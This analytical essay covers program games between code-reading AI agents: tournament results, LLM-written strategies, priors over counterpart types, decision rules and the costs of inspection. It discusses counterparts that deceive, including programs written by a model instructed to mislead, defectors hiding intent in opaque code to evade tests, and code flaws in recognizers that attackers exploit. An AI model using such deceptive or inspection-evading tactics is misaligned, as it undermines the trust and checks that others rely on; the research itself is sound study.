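| selbram | Simulated opponents, but defected in every original match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated opponents, with a trap for other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
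| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

Two programs that examined their opponents finished ahead of every random one, so the original result made source analysis look less useful than it was. But neither did well by cooperating. Quinn's nine-second wait was meant to make simulators run out of time and lose a point. That makes sense in a contest for first place, but an agent that earns money for its owner usually gains nothing from making its counterpart poorer.

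Twenty-one programs is a very small sample of designs. CooperateBots made up 14% of the field, but the 95% confidence interval for their share of a larger population of such entrants is 3% to 36%. Their share matters because the earlier calculations assumed that the agent meets no unconditional cooperators. At 14%, a test that admitted them all would lower the agent's average payoff by 0.29 per encounter, because the agent would cooperate with programs it could have exploited. The shares of rare designs are even harder to estimate. Schemes B and C in the earlier example broke even at a coverage of 5%, and a design with that share would be absent from a random field of 21 about a third of the time.

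The entrants were bad at predicting which programs they would face, though they shared a forum and had discussed strategy for weeks. The entrant whose simulating program never cooperated had expected many more programs like it, and more mutual cooperation. Another entrant removed a check that would have exploited CooperateBots, then found that there were three of them. One commenter thought that people who worked hard on their programs had planned for opponents who did the same, while most of the field did something simple.

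The successor tournament in 2014, which had a built-in simulator, drew very different programs. The game now lasted 100 rounds. Of the eleven programs, eight used simulation, one always defected and none always cooperated. The same three programs shared first place in 963 of 1,000 runs of the elimination tournament. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. A developer who had used the 2013 field as a prior would have been wrong only a year later, in the same community. Most of the difference probably came from the change in tools and rules, so a developer should ask what tools today's agent builders have before using frequencies from any contest.

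Neither set of programs looks much like a population of commercial agents. The entrants were volunteers with limited time, many of them new to the language in 2013, and each could submit only one program. A company may run a million copies of one design. That design's share of encounters, which the marginal rule needs, would then differ greatly from its share of authors.

### Programs written by language models

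Language models can write many more programs than the members of a forum can, and they may write the code of real agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave the model Kimi-K2 one of three instructions: maximize its score, do so cooperatively and without deception, or do so using deception where that helped. In each of ten stages, the model wrote a program that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read the opposing program's code. Before writing its next program, the model saw the opponent's last one and the results so far. They ran each pairing ten times.

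Programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage, then became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. All three kinds of agent tended to do best against cooperatively instructed opponents. According to the model that judged the programs, only the deceptively instructed agents often wrote code mainly meant to mislead. The researchers also calculated what would happen if successful types spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, about collecting coins, the plain score-maximizers took over.

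These frequencies are hard for a developer to use because they depend on the instructions, and nobody knows what mixture of instructions other agents' owners will give. Tit-for-tat also needs earlier rounds to copy, so the drift towards it is weak evidence about one-shot encounters, for which the first stage is a better guide. Finally, one model wrote every program, so the ten repetitions reduce the noise in that model's behavior but don't show what another model would write.

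The same researchers asked language models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. This is evidence about how often a recognizer built on a language model would err, and so about b and m in the marginal rule, but not about which designs exist.

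*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses nine strategies written as short English documents instead of code. In each round, one player decides whether to split a sum with the other or keep it all. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both documents and determines which choice the first player's strategy implies. A strategy that shares exactly with those who would share with it finished first, and unconditional sharing came eighth. Unconditional taking came last because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. The tournament contained one copy of each archetype, so it shows which strategies do well in an even mixture, not which ones people or models would submit. Under the payoffs used, being misread as undeserving reduces a strategy's payoff about five times as much as wrongly sharing with someone else.

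### What developers declare

A developer could also ask other developers what they are building. One CooperateBot in the 2013 tournament came from this approach. Its author copied many of the strategies people had described in the discussion thread, ran them against each other, and found that a CooperateBot ranked fairly high, but it finished near the bottom of the actual tournament. Another participant pointed out that people who design programs to exploit others have little reason to describe them in public.

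Declarations can be dishonest as well as incomplete. Before the same tournament, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but it defected against exactly those programs. An agent that reads the counterpart's code can discover such a lie when they meet, but by then the agent's developer has already used the declaration to decide which recognizers to build. Published source code is better evidence than a description. One participant proposed that programs come with machine-checkable proofs of claims about themselves, which would let a developer trust a declaration without analyzing the code. Even then, the developer would need to know how many agents run the published version.

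### Beliefs over a list of types

Researchers in *ad hoc teamwork*, who build agents that must work with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination, have studied how to act on evidence like this. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes the traditional approach as keeping a list of possible partner types and updating the probability of each as the partner acts. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type as any program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. An expert can write the types by hand, or a computer can generate them from past data or the task description.

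The agent updates its prior with Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each type proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as observed. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner always reciprocates cooperation and a 40% chance that it tosses a coin each round. The agent cooperates three times and the partner does too. A reciprocator would do this with probability 1 and a coin-tosser with probability 1/8, so the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. The probability that the partner is a reciprocator is now 0.6/0.65, or about 92%.

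Duclaux and colleagues build such beliefs into the program game. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs instead of the opponent's code. Under full transparency, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program. If the distribution is the same whatever program the opponent submits, it carries no information about the opponent's choice.

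*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first version 2015) tested how much the prior matters when the agent can learn, by comparing ten ways of setting it. The tests used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. Partner types were generated in three ways: as agents that lead or follow towards a target outcome, as evolved decision trees, and as evolved neural networks. The agent always had ten types on its list, including the true one. It played either a randomly chosen type for 100 rounds or one of two kinds of learning opponent for 10,000 rounds.

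The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty, but its prior still had a significant effect on long-run payoffs in many cases. Different priors led to different opening moves, the partner adapted to those moves, and the two sometimes stayed in a worse pattern of play even after the agent had identified the partner's type. Planning further ahead could reduce the effect, because the agent could then see how to return to a better pattern. But planning only slightly further ahead, when that was still not far enough, sometimes increased the effect.

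Albrecht and colleagues also found that a computer could choose useful priors automatically. One method gave each type a weight proportional to the tenth power of the payoff the agent could earn against it. This optimistic prior consistently earned the agent more than equal weights did. The method suits games in which a wrong guess affects only a few rounds. It would be dangerous in a one-shot program game, because a type against which the agent could earn 3 would get 59,049 times the weight of a type against which it could earn 1, and the agent would have no later round to correct a wrong guess.

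The study applies only partly to program games. An agent that reads source code may identify its counterpart's type before acting, so the prior matters mostly earlier, when the developer decides which tests to build. In the runs against learning opponents, the researchers also removed games in which the opponent had a dominant action, a class that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. More fundamentally, ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that partners want to collaborate, which *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists among the field's key assumptions. A mimic violates this assumption.

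### A design that is not on the list

The same definition of ad hoc teamwork allows the list of types to be incomplete, which it nearly always will be. Bayes' rule can't fix this, because a type with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Suppose the agent that is 92% sure it has met a reciprocator is really facing a program that cooperates three times and then defects. Before the fourth round, the agent expects cooperation with 96% probability. After the defection, it rules out the reciprocator and wrongly becomes certain that its partner is a coin-tosser.

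Theorems about learning from play therefore need an assumption about the prior. In the best-known one, by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, players' predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if the players give positive probability to every event that can actually happen. Albrecht and colleagues extend the result to their own model and offer a statistical test that an agent can run during play to check whether the partner's actions fit a hypothesized type. An agent can learn from a failed test that its list of types is wrong, but it needs repeated play to collect the data.

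A 2018 list of designs for program games might have contained exact matching, proof search and simulation, but it would have missed a newer design. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* suggests that a practical entrant today would send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on the summary it gets back. That program is neither a proof searcher nor a simulator in the earlier sense, and whether it cooperates with FairBot depends on how a language model interprets FairBot's code.

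A developer can reserve some probability for unknown designs. This doesn't determine which test to build for them, but it favors tests that can accept designs their author never thought of, such as FairBot's, over exact matching. If two schemes cover the known designs equally well, the one that tests behavior is the better hedge. It doesn't help with designs too complex for a proof of how they will behave, which probably include agents that contain a language model.

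### Errors that developers share

Consulting several developers, or several language models, helps catch individual mistakes only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although three different companies built the models. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as possible causes.

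If n estimates are equally noisy and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of a single estimate. With r = 0.78 and ten estimates, this factor is 0.80, so averaging reduces the typical error by only about 10%, compared with 68% if the errors were independent. Agreement between models can therefore be weak evidence. The value 0.78 is only an illustration, because it comes from forecasting questions rather than guesses about how common a scheme is.

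Developers who rely on better models to list the plausible counterpart designs could still all leave out the same one, and each would see the others' lists as confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they have different providers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

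Shared reasoning also makes a developer's own first idea a reasonable guess about what others will build. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code at about the same time as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. A developer who finds a design natural should probably raise its share in the prior. But this can go wrong, as it did for the 2013 entrants who wrote complicated programs and guessed correctly only about one another.

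### Records that hide wrongful refusals

Past encounters seem the most relevant evidence because they come from the agent's actual environment, but their outcomes don't show whether a narrow agent wrongly refused a counterpart or met an unconditional defector, since both cases end in mutual defection. Suppose 300 of 1,000 counterparts passed the agent's test and cooperated, and the other 700 encounters ended in mutual defection. Based on those outcomes, a new scheme's marginal coverage could be anything from 0 to 70%.

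A commenter on the 2013 tournament concluded from the results that selbram's program was effectively a DefectBot. Selbram then explained that the program imitated opponents that passed a check on how they reproduced their own code. It could cooperate, but no opponent had passed the check.

More of the same data doesn't help. Game theorists call this kind of stable situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's beliefs fit everything the player observes, but may be wrong about what would happen after an action the player never takes. The narrow agent believes that strangers defect, so it defects, and they defect in response.

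An agent that reads source code can store the code of the counterparts it refuses, and its developer can later run that code against a version of the agent that supports the new scheme. Most decision-makers can't test their refusals this way. The test takes few resources and puts no payoffs at risk. It fails when the counterpart's behavior depends on a remote service or on a language model that has since changed. It also misses counterparts that read the agent's published code and never approached the agent.

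To learn how conditional cooperators would respond to a new scheme, the developer has to show them a program that contains it, for example by running the new version in a random 5% of encounters. Occasionally cooperating with strangers at random is a poor substitute, because a FairBot that reads the code of an agent that usually defects will find no proof of cooperation and defect. Suppose the scheme lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points per encounter. Over 10,000 encounters, the trial covers 500 and loses at most 50 points in total, apart from any losses to mimics. If no counterpart in the trial uses the scheme, the true share of counterparts that use it is very likely below 1%. If 75 do, the estimate is 15%, give or take about three percentage points. The trial also reveals which existing partners stop cooperating because the code has changed.

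### Choosing without a reliable prior

Before such a trial, a developer may know only a range for the share of encounters that involve a scheme's users. Suppose that range is 0 to 30%, and that supporting the scheme lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 in every encounter but adds 2 whenever the agent meets a user. If the share is s, supporting the scheme changes the average payoff by 2s − 0.1. *Regret* is the difference between the payoff of the developer's choice and the payoff of the best choice at the true share.

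| | Change if share is 0 | Change if share is 0.3 | Average if all shares are equally likely | Worst change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the scheme | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Omit it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximizing expected value means supporting the scheme if the developer's average estimate of s is above 5%. With equal weight on every share, the average is 15%, so the developer supports it. *Minimax regret*, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, gives the same result, because the largest regret is 0.1 from supporting the scheme and 0.5 from omitting it. Under the worst-case payoff rule, the developer omits it. That rule is of little use here because it excludes any scheme that lowers the payoff when nobody uses it, whenever it is possible that nobody will.

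Minimax regret doesn't need a prior, but it does need a range of possible shares, and the top of that range can decide the result. In this example, the rule favors supporting the scheme only if the highest possible share is above 10%. If none of the 21 programs in a tournament used a design, its share could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the rule favors supporting the scheme. With 29 programs and still no example, the limit falls below 10% and the rule favors omitting it. The rule also ignores how likely the extremes are. If a developer has good reason to think that the share is 0 with probability 95% and 30% with probability 5%, the expected share is 1.5% and supporting the scheme loses 0.07 per encounter in expectation, but minimax regret still favors supporting it.

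Adding an option that the agent does not choose can also change its choice under minimax regret. Suppose the agent has room for only one scheme, and a rival scheme would gain 0.5 if the first has no users and lose 0.2 if the first has 30%. The largest regret is now 0.6 for the first scheme, 0.7 for the rival and 0.5 for supporting neither. The agent therefore supports neither scheme instead of the first, although the first scheme's payoffs have not changed.

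Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested all three rules on agents that learn. The agents played a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. The agents trained with nine partner policies, such as tit-for-tat and pure defection. The researchers then tested them with 512 new partners that behaved similarly to the original nine.

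| Training rule | Average, known partners | Average, new partners | Worst payoff, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

Each rule did best on its own measure with the partners it trained on, but with new partners the worst-case rule also had the highest average. One likely reason is that the new partners were random variations on the old ones and punished defection less reliably, which would help an agent that mostly defects. The worst-case rule's largest regret, 9, equals the difference between three rounds of mutual cooperation (worth 12) and three of mutual defection (worth 3).

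Training against the worst possible mixture of partners also limited what the worst-case agent could learn. That mixture was a pure defector, so the agent stopped meeting cooperators and, Villin and colleagues report, never learned how to respond to them. In a second experiment, a cooking game in which partners share the rewards, the researchers kept a 5% chance of drawing a random partner so that the agent would keep meeting all of them. In this game, the worst-case rule did better than equal weights on both average and worst score with new partners. A bad partner in the cooking game is only clumsy, so the agent can prepare for one without giving up on cooperation.

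None of the rules protects against a design far from those on the list. Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how far worst-case performance can fall with new partners, provided every new partner is close to some training partner. For the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, their formula allows a fall of up to 11.25 points. The worst-case agent was only guaranteed 3 points to begin with, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here, even though the measured results held up.

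A developer who runs many agents can get a lower largest regret than either option in the table by having only some of them support the scheme. If five-sixths support it, the regret is about 0.083 whether the share turns out to be 0 or 0.3, compared with a largest regret of 0.1 when every agent supports it. Dividing the agents also lets the developer compare how the two versions do and replace the range with an estimate.

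## How much should an agent spend on inspecting a counterpart?

The marginal rule treats the inspection cost c as known. In practice, c depends on the kind of test, the counterpart's code, and how long the agent keeps trying before it gives up and defects. An agent can also skip the inspection and simply refuse or trust the counterpart.

### What each kind of test costs

Comparing two texts takes by far the least computation of any test. The program reads both texts character by character and stops at the first difference, so it never reads past the end of the shorter one.

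A proof search is quick if it finds a proof early, but a failed search has to check every candidate up to the length limit. If the candidates are all strings over a 50-symbol alphabet, raising the limit by one character makes a failed search take about 50 times as much computation. Most of the computation therefore goes to counterparts that the agent refuses. Lowering the limit saves computation, but if it is too low, even two FairBots defect against each other.

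The amount of computation needed for simulation depends on ε, the probability that a simulating program cooperates without running its counterpart. Let L be the average number of simulations when two such programs with the same ε meet. With probability ε, the first program runs no simulation. Otherwise it runs one, and the simulated program follows the same procedure. So L = (1 − ε)(1 + L), which gives L = (1 − ε)/ε, or about 1/ε when ε is small. Filan finds this repeated simulation wasteful compared with cooperation through Löb's theorem, where the length of the proof does not depend on ε.

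| ε | Average number of simulations | Simulations needed to finish 99% of encounters | Average loss to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 11 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 43 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 458 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,602 | 0.001 |

At ε = 0.01, a time limit that allows only the average number of simulations would cut off 37% of the chains (third column).

Counterparts gain nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3, so ε could be much larger than 0.01 without giving them a reason to defect. At ε = 1/3, the average chain has only two simulations. The agent therefore needs long chains only to keep its losses to defectors small.

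A developer can choose ε to balance losses to defectors against computation. Suppose defectors make up a share d of encounters, other simulating programs make up a share s, and each simulation reduces the payoff by κ. If all the simulating programs use the same ε, the total loss is dε + sκ(1 − ε)/ε, which is lowest at ε = √(sκ/d). With equal shares and κ = 0.0001, the best ε is 0.01. If κ is a hundred times larger, the best ε is 0.1. But each developer would rather have the other choose the larger ε, because a larger value saves computation for both programs, while only the program that uses it loses more to defectors. When a program with ε = 0.01 meets one with ε = 0.1, the average chain has about 17 simulations, instead of the 99 it would have if both used 0.01.

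Simulation takes more computation with more players. For three or more, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses programs that treat the game as repeated and simulate every program, including themselves, at each earlier step. Each program has a probability ε of stopping at any given step, so the programs halt with probability 1. But if at least two of them have an ε below 1/2, their expected running time is infinite, because the number of simulations at least doubles with each step while the chance of reaching another step falls only by a factor of 1 − ε. Nearly all of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time becomes finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε. Three players with ε = 0.01 need about 300 distinct simulations on average.

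The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to eliminate the chain. Its program edits the counterpart's code so that every call back to the program returns "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code could still defect. The simulating program passes this check easily, but two copies of the editing program defect against each other. Neither copy contains a call that the edit would replace, so the edit changes nothing and the check can't determine what the other copy will do. A comment on the post suggests limiting computation instead, by having each program give the programs it simulates part of a fixed budget of steps.

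### When a test is worth its price

Suppose a share q of counterparts will cooperate if the agent does, and the rest will defect. A perfect test reveals which kind the agent has met but lowers its payoff by 0.2. The agent's expected payoff is 1 if it refuses everyone, 3q if it trusts everyone, and 3q + (1 − q) − 0.2 = 0.8 + 2q if it inspects everyone.

| Share that will cooperate | Refuse everyone | Trust everyone | Inspect everyone |
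|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **1** | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | **1.8** |
| 0.9 | 1 | **2.7** | 2.6 |

If a test costs 0.2, inspecting beats refusing when q is above 0.1 and beats trusting when q is below 0.8. The most an agent should pay for a perfect test is the smaller of 2q and 1 − q, which peaks at 2/3 when q = 1/3, so no test that costs more than 2/3 is worth running on everyone. If the payoffs are ten times as large and the test still costs 0.2, the thresholds move to 0.01 and 0.98.

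An imperfect test is worth less, especially when most counterparts are cooperative. If the test wrongly rejects 10% of cooperators and wrongly accepts 10% of defectors, the most the agent should spend on it at q = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.35. At q = 0.8 it falls from 0.2 to 0.02, because the loss from rejecting cooperators nearly cancels the benefit of catching defectors.

The share of cooperators may itself depend on how much agents inspect each other. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A conscience binds people to actions that will later seem unattractive, but others may trust someone who visibly has one. In his model, honest people can spend resources to find out whether a partner is honest. If nearly everyone is honest, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so dishonest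 people go undetected and prosper. As they become more common, honest people start inspecting again and find each other, and the advantage of dishonesty disappears. The population therefore remains mixed.

The same thing can happen with the 0.2 test. Suppose cooperators inspect whenever that earns more than trusting, and the type with the higher payoff becomes more common. When the cooperators' share of the population, q, is between 10% and 80%, they inspect and earn 0.8 + 2q. Defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread. Above 80%, cooperators stop inspecting and earn 3q, while defectors earn 1 + 4q, so defectors spread. The population settles at 80% cooperators, where 45% of all agents inspect, 35% trust and 20% defect, and all three groups earn 2.4. With no defectors, everyone could trust and earn 3.

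When agents meet at random, cooperation dies out if fewer than 10% of them cooperate, because agents that inspect then earn less than defectors. Frank's honest people can avoid this danger by seeking each other out. The mixed population also depends on agents adjusting their inspection quickly. If inspection spreads only as fast as cooperation, through developers copying whatever earns more, small disturbances around the balance grow into ever wider swings.

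### Paying to simulate

At the 80% balance, the test is worth exactly what it costs. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove a similar result in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their games, one player can pay to simulate the other, which reveals the other's action, and then choose the best response to it. In any equilibrium where that player simulates only some of the time, the information is worth exactly the cost of simulating.

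Their main example is an investor, Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to defect and walks away. Simulating the AI costs $7,000. In one equilibrium she still walks away, but in another she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company defects 7% of the time. The company then averages $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, because defecting gains it $150,000 but succeeds only one time in six. Alice earns $16,250 on average.

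Making simulation cheaper doesn't lead Alice to use it more often. She has to simulate five times out of six to make the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and this figure depends only on the company's payoffs. If the cost falls to $1,000, the company defects 1% of the time and Alice's average payoff rises to $23,750.

In this example the company can't see how often Alice inspects, but an agent with public source code can commit to a rate. If Alice could commit to simulating slightly more than five times out of six, the company would do better by always cooperating, and she would earn almost $19,200. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that skips inspection with probability 1/2 gives an outright defector (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average, the same as mutual cooperation. Inspecting a little over half the time therefore gives counterparts no reason to defect, at about half the cost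 of inspecting everyone. The simulating program works the same way, since ε is the probability that it skips inspection. However, a committed rate deters only developers who respond to the agent's code. Programs already written to defect will exploit every skipped inspection, so the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8 still apply to them.

Simulation also needs commitment to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who learns the other's action and then chooses the best response will always defect. The simulating program avoids this because its code commits it to cooperate when its counterpart does.

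Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. More precisely, both players must do better when the simulated player can commit to an action than in any equilibrium of the original game. (The theorem also has a technical condition about ties.) For games in general, it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation helps, and it can hurt either player or both:

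- In a zero-sum game, any benefit to the simulator comes at the other player's expense.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free. In one game, the second player has an action that is best whatever the first does, and the first earns 2 by responding to it. If the first player is known to simulate, the second can choose the other action instead, which changes the best response. The first player then earns 1, and the second earns 2 instead of 1.
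- Simulation can hurt both players when one needs to keep a secret. Two partners would profit from a joint business that keeps its money behind one partner's password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business.

In another of their games, both players can profit only if simulation takes some resources, but not too many. The game is unfair to one player if they never simulate, and unfair to the other if they always do. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that making an agent easier to inspect always improves the outcome.

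These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate, that an agent can't tell when someone is simulating it, and that the counterpart runs the code it showed.

### Randomness the simulator can't predict

Accurate simulation is harder if the counterpart makes random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns the probability of each action, but not which action the counterpart will take.

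In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice can lend money to a robot built by another player, Bob. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both gain 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2. If Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, he can make it defect 1% of the time and Alice will still trust it after simulating, because trusting still has a positive expected value. She can't recover the 2 she paid to simulate, so Bob can lower the cooperation rate almost to 83% before she stops trusting the robot. At 84%, trusting earns her only 0.8 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating. Alice therefore never simulates, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend. The paper proves that this kind of simulation can't improve the outcome for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, provided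 the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both.

The result changes if Alice can choose to trust the robot only partially, without the robot detecting it. Suppose partial trust earns each player 10 if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses only 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice does better with partial trust than with full trust, and Bob then earns less, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. At 88%, full trust is worth almost 6 to Alice, enough to make simulating worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88% robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. An agent that negotiates contracts could create a similar incentive by offering smaller contracts to counterparts that are slightly less reliable.

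Simulation of this kind can also help when players must solve a trust problem and a coordination problem together. It can be better than predicting the exact action when privacy matters. In the password example, a program that draws the password at random when it runs would reveal only that the password is random.

An agent that can run a counterpart but not read its probabilities has to estimate them from repeated runs. A program that defects 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not defecting in 100 runs, and it takes 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The simulating program copies the result of a single run, which makes it defect more often against counterparts that defect more often, so it doesn't need an estimate.

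### Which test to run first

An agent that supports several schemes can run their tests one at a time and stop once the counterpart passes one. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a cost for opening it, and can keep only the best reward found. Each box has a *reservation price* z, the reward already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent about opening it. Without discounting for time, z is the value at which the average improvement over z from opening the box, counted as zero when its reward is below z, equals the cost of opening it. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

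If an agent would otherwise refuse to cooperate, it gains R − P = 2 when the counterpart passes a reliable test and nothing when the counterpart fails. If running a test lowers the agent's payoff by c and the counterpart passes with probability p, the test's reservation value z satisfies p(2 − z) = c, so z = 2 − c/p. The agent should therefore run tests in increasing order of c/p and skip any test with c/p above 2. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the test results are assumed to be independent.

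| Test | Chance of passing | Cost | c/p | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | First |
| Simulation | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Second |
| Proof search | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Third |
| Detailed review by a language model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | Never |

A counterpart is most likely to pass the proof search, but the agent runs that test third because it spends so much more on it than on the other two. With the tests in this order, the agent spends an average of 0.095 per encounter. Running the proof search before the simulation would raise this to 0.112, and running all three tests on every counterpart would raise it to 0.130.

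A deadline can change the order of the tests. If the agent has time for only one test, it should choose the proof search, which has a net value of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for simulation. Weitzman warns that his rule doesn't determine the best order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes.

Overlap between tests can change when the agent should stop inspecting. Many counterparts that pass a proof test would also pass a simulation test, so failing one makes passing the other less likely. If failing the simulation lowers the chance of passing the proof search from 40% to 4%, c/p for the proof search rises to 2.5, and the agent should stop and defect. Weitzman's rule assumes independent rewards, and he expected the best strategy to be very complicated without that assumption. But *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal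 for a large class of learning rules.

The agent may also trust a counterpart without testing it, which corresponds to taking a box without opening it. Weitzman's model rules this out, but Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that allowing it can change both the order of inspection and the stopping rule. When most counterparts cooperate, an agent that follows Weitzman's rule could run several tests that aren't worth running.

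### Counterparts that choose to be hard to inspect

The developer of a counterpart can make its code harder or easier to analyse, whereas nobody in Weitzman's model chooses how much effort a box takes to open. His rule still works when the effort is random, as long as it is independent of everything else, and the agent can then use the average effort. The agent can't do this if defectors tend to hide what they do in complicated code, because a slow test is then evidence that the counterpart will defect.

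Suppose half of all counterparts are cooperators, and a test finishes within one second for 95% of these cooperators. The other half are defectors whose code is so tangled that the test never finishes. After one second without a result, the chance that the counterpart is a cooperator has fallen from 50% to under 5%. Continuing can gain at most 0.095 on average, so the agent should stop unless finishing the test would cost less than that. Unlike the searcher in Weitzman's model, who must pay the full cost of opening a box, an agent can stop a test at any time, which helps limit the cost of inspecting defectors.

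A time limit also makes an agent reject honest counterparts that take too long to inspect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that every method that must reach a conclusion with limited resources has this problem.

Weitzman also assumes that the contents of the boxes don't depend on the searcher's strategy. In a program game, counterparts can read the agent's order of tests, its time limits and what it does when a test runs out of time. If the agent defects when time runs out, a defector with opaque code earns 1, the same as a defector whose code is easy to read. If the agent cooperates instead, the opaque defector earns 5, which gives developers a reason to write code that no test can finish analysing. An agent should therefore defect against counterparts whose inspection it can't finish, even if most counterparts are cooperative. If it is going to trust some counterparts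 without a completed inspection, it needs to pick them at random, before it sees how complicated their code is.

Cooperative counterparts have an incentive to make inspection easier. Kovařík and colleagues note that someone who wants to be trusted might make their robot easier to understand, or even pay part of the cost of inspection. They doubt that this could bring the cost to zero, because the inspector would be tempted to put in less effort and keep some of the subsidy.

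In program games, a counterpart that knows the agent's program can make inspection easier by finding a proof that it will cooperate and sending it with its code. Finding a 1,000-character proof by brute force could require trying more strings than any computer could handle, but checking one takes little more work than reading it. The agent can check any proof it receives before running its own search, and a defector can't supply a valid one if the proof system is sound. The counterpart then does most of the computation, and it has to find the proof only once for each version of the agent it expects to meet.

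## How does each added scheme expose the agent to exploitation?

Every test makes the agent handle text from a stranger, who may have written it to harm the agent. In a *false acceptance*, the test works as its developer specified but accepts a counterpart that then defects. A *code flaw* is a mistake in the recognizer's program, which an attacker may be able to use to crash the agent or change decisions unrelated to the scheme.

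In the marginal rule, m covers false acceptances and a covers code flaws. The terms are separate because a false acceptance loses the agent only P − S, or 1 point, in one encounter, while a code flaw can lose it everything it controls. A scheme can also carry one of these risks without much of the other.

| Scheme | Can a defector pass if the code works as specified? | What the agent does with the counterpart's code |
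|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of the whole text | No | Compares it with its own |
| Matching that ignores part of the text | Yes, if the ignored part can change the action | Splits it up, then compares |
| Proof search | No, if the proof system is sound | Translates it into logic |
| Simulation | Yes, with probability ε or more | Runs it |
| Similarity score | Yes, if a defecting program scores as close enough | Depends on the score |
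| Review by a language model | Yes, if the model misjudges it | Gives it to the model as input |

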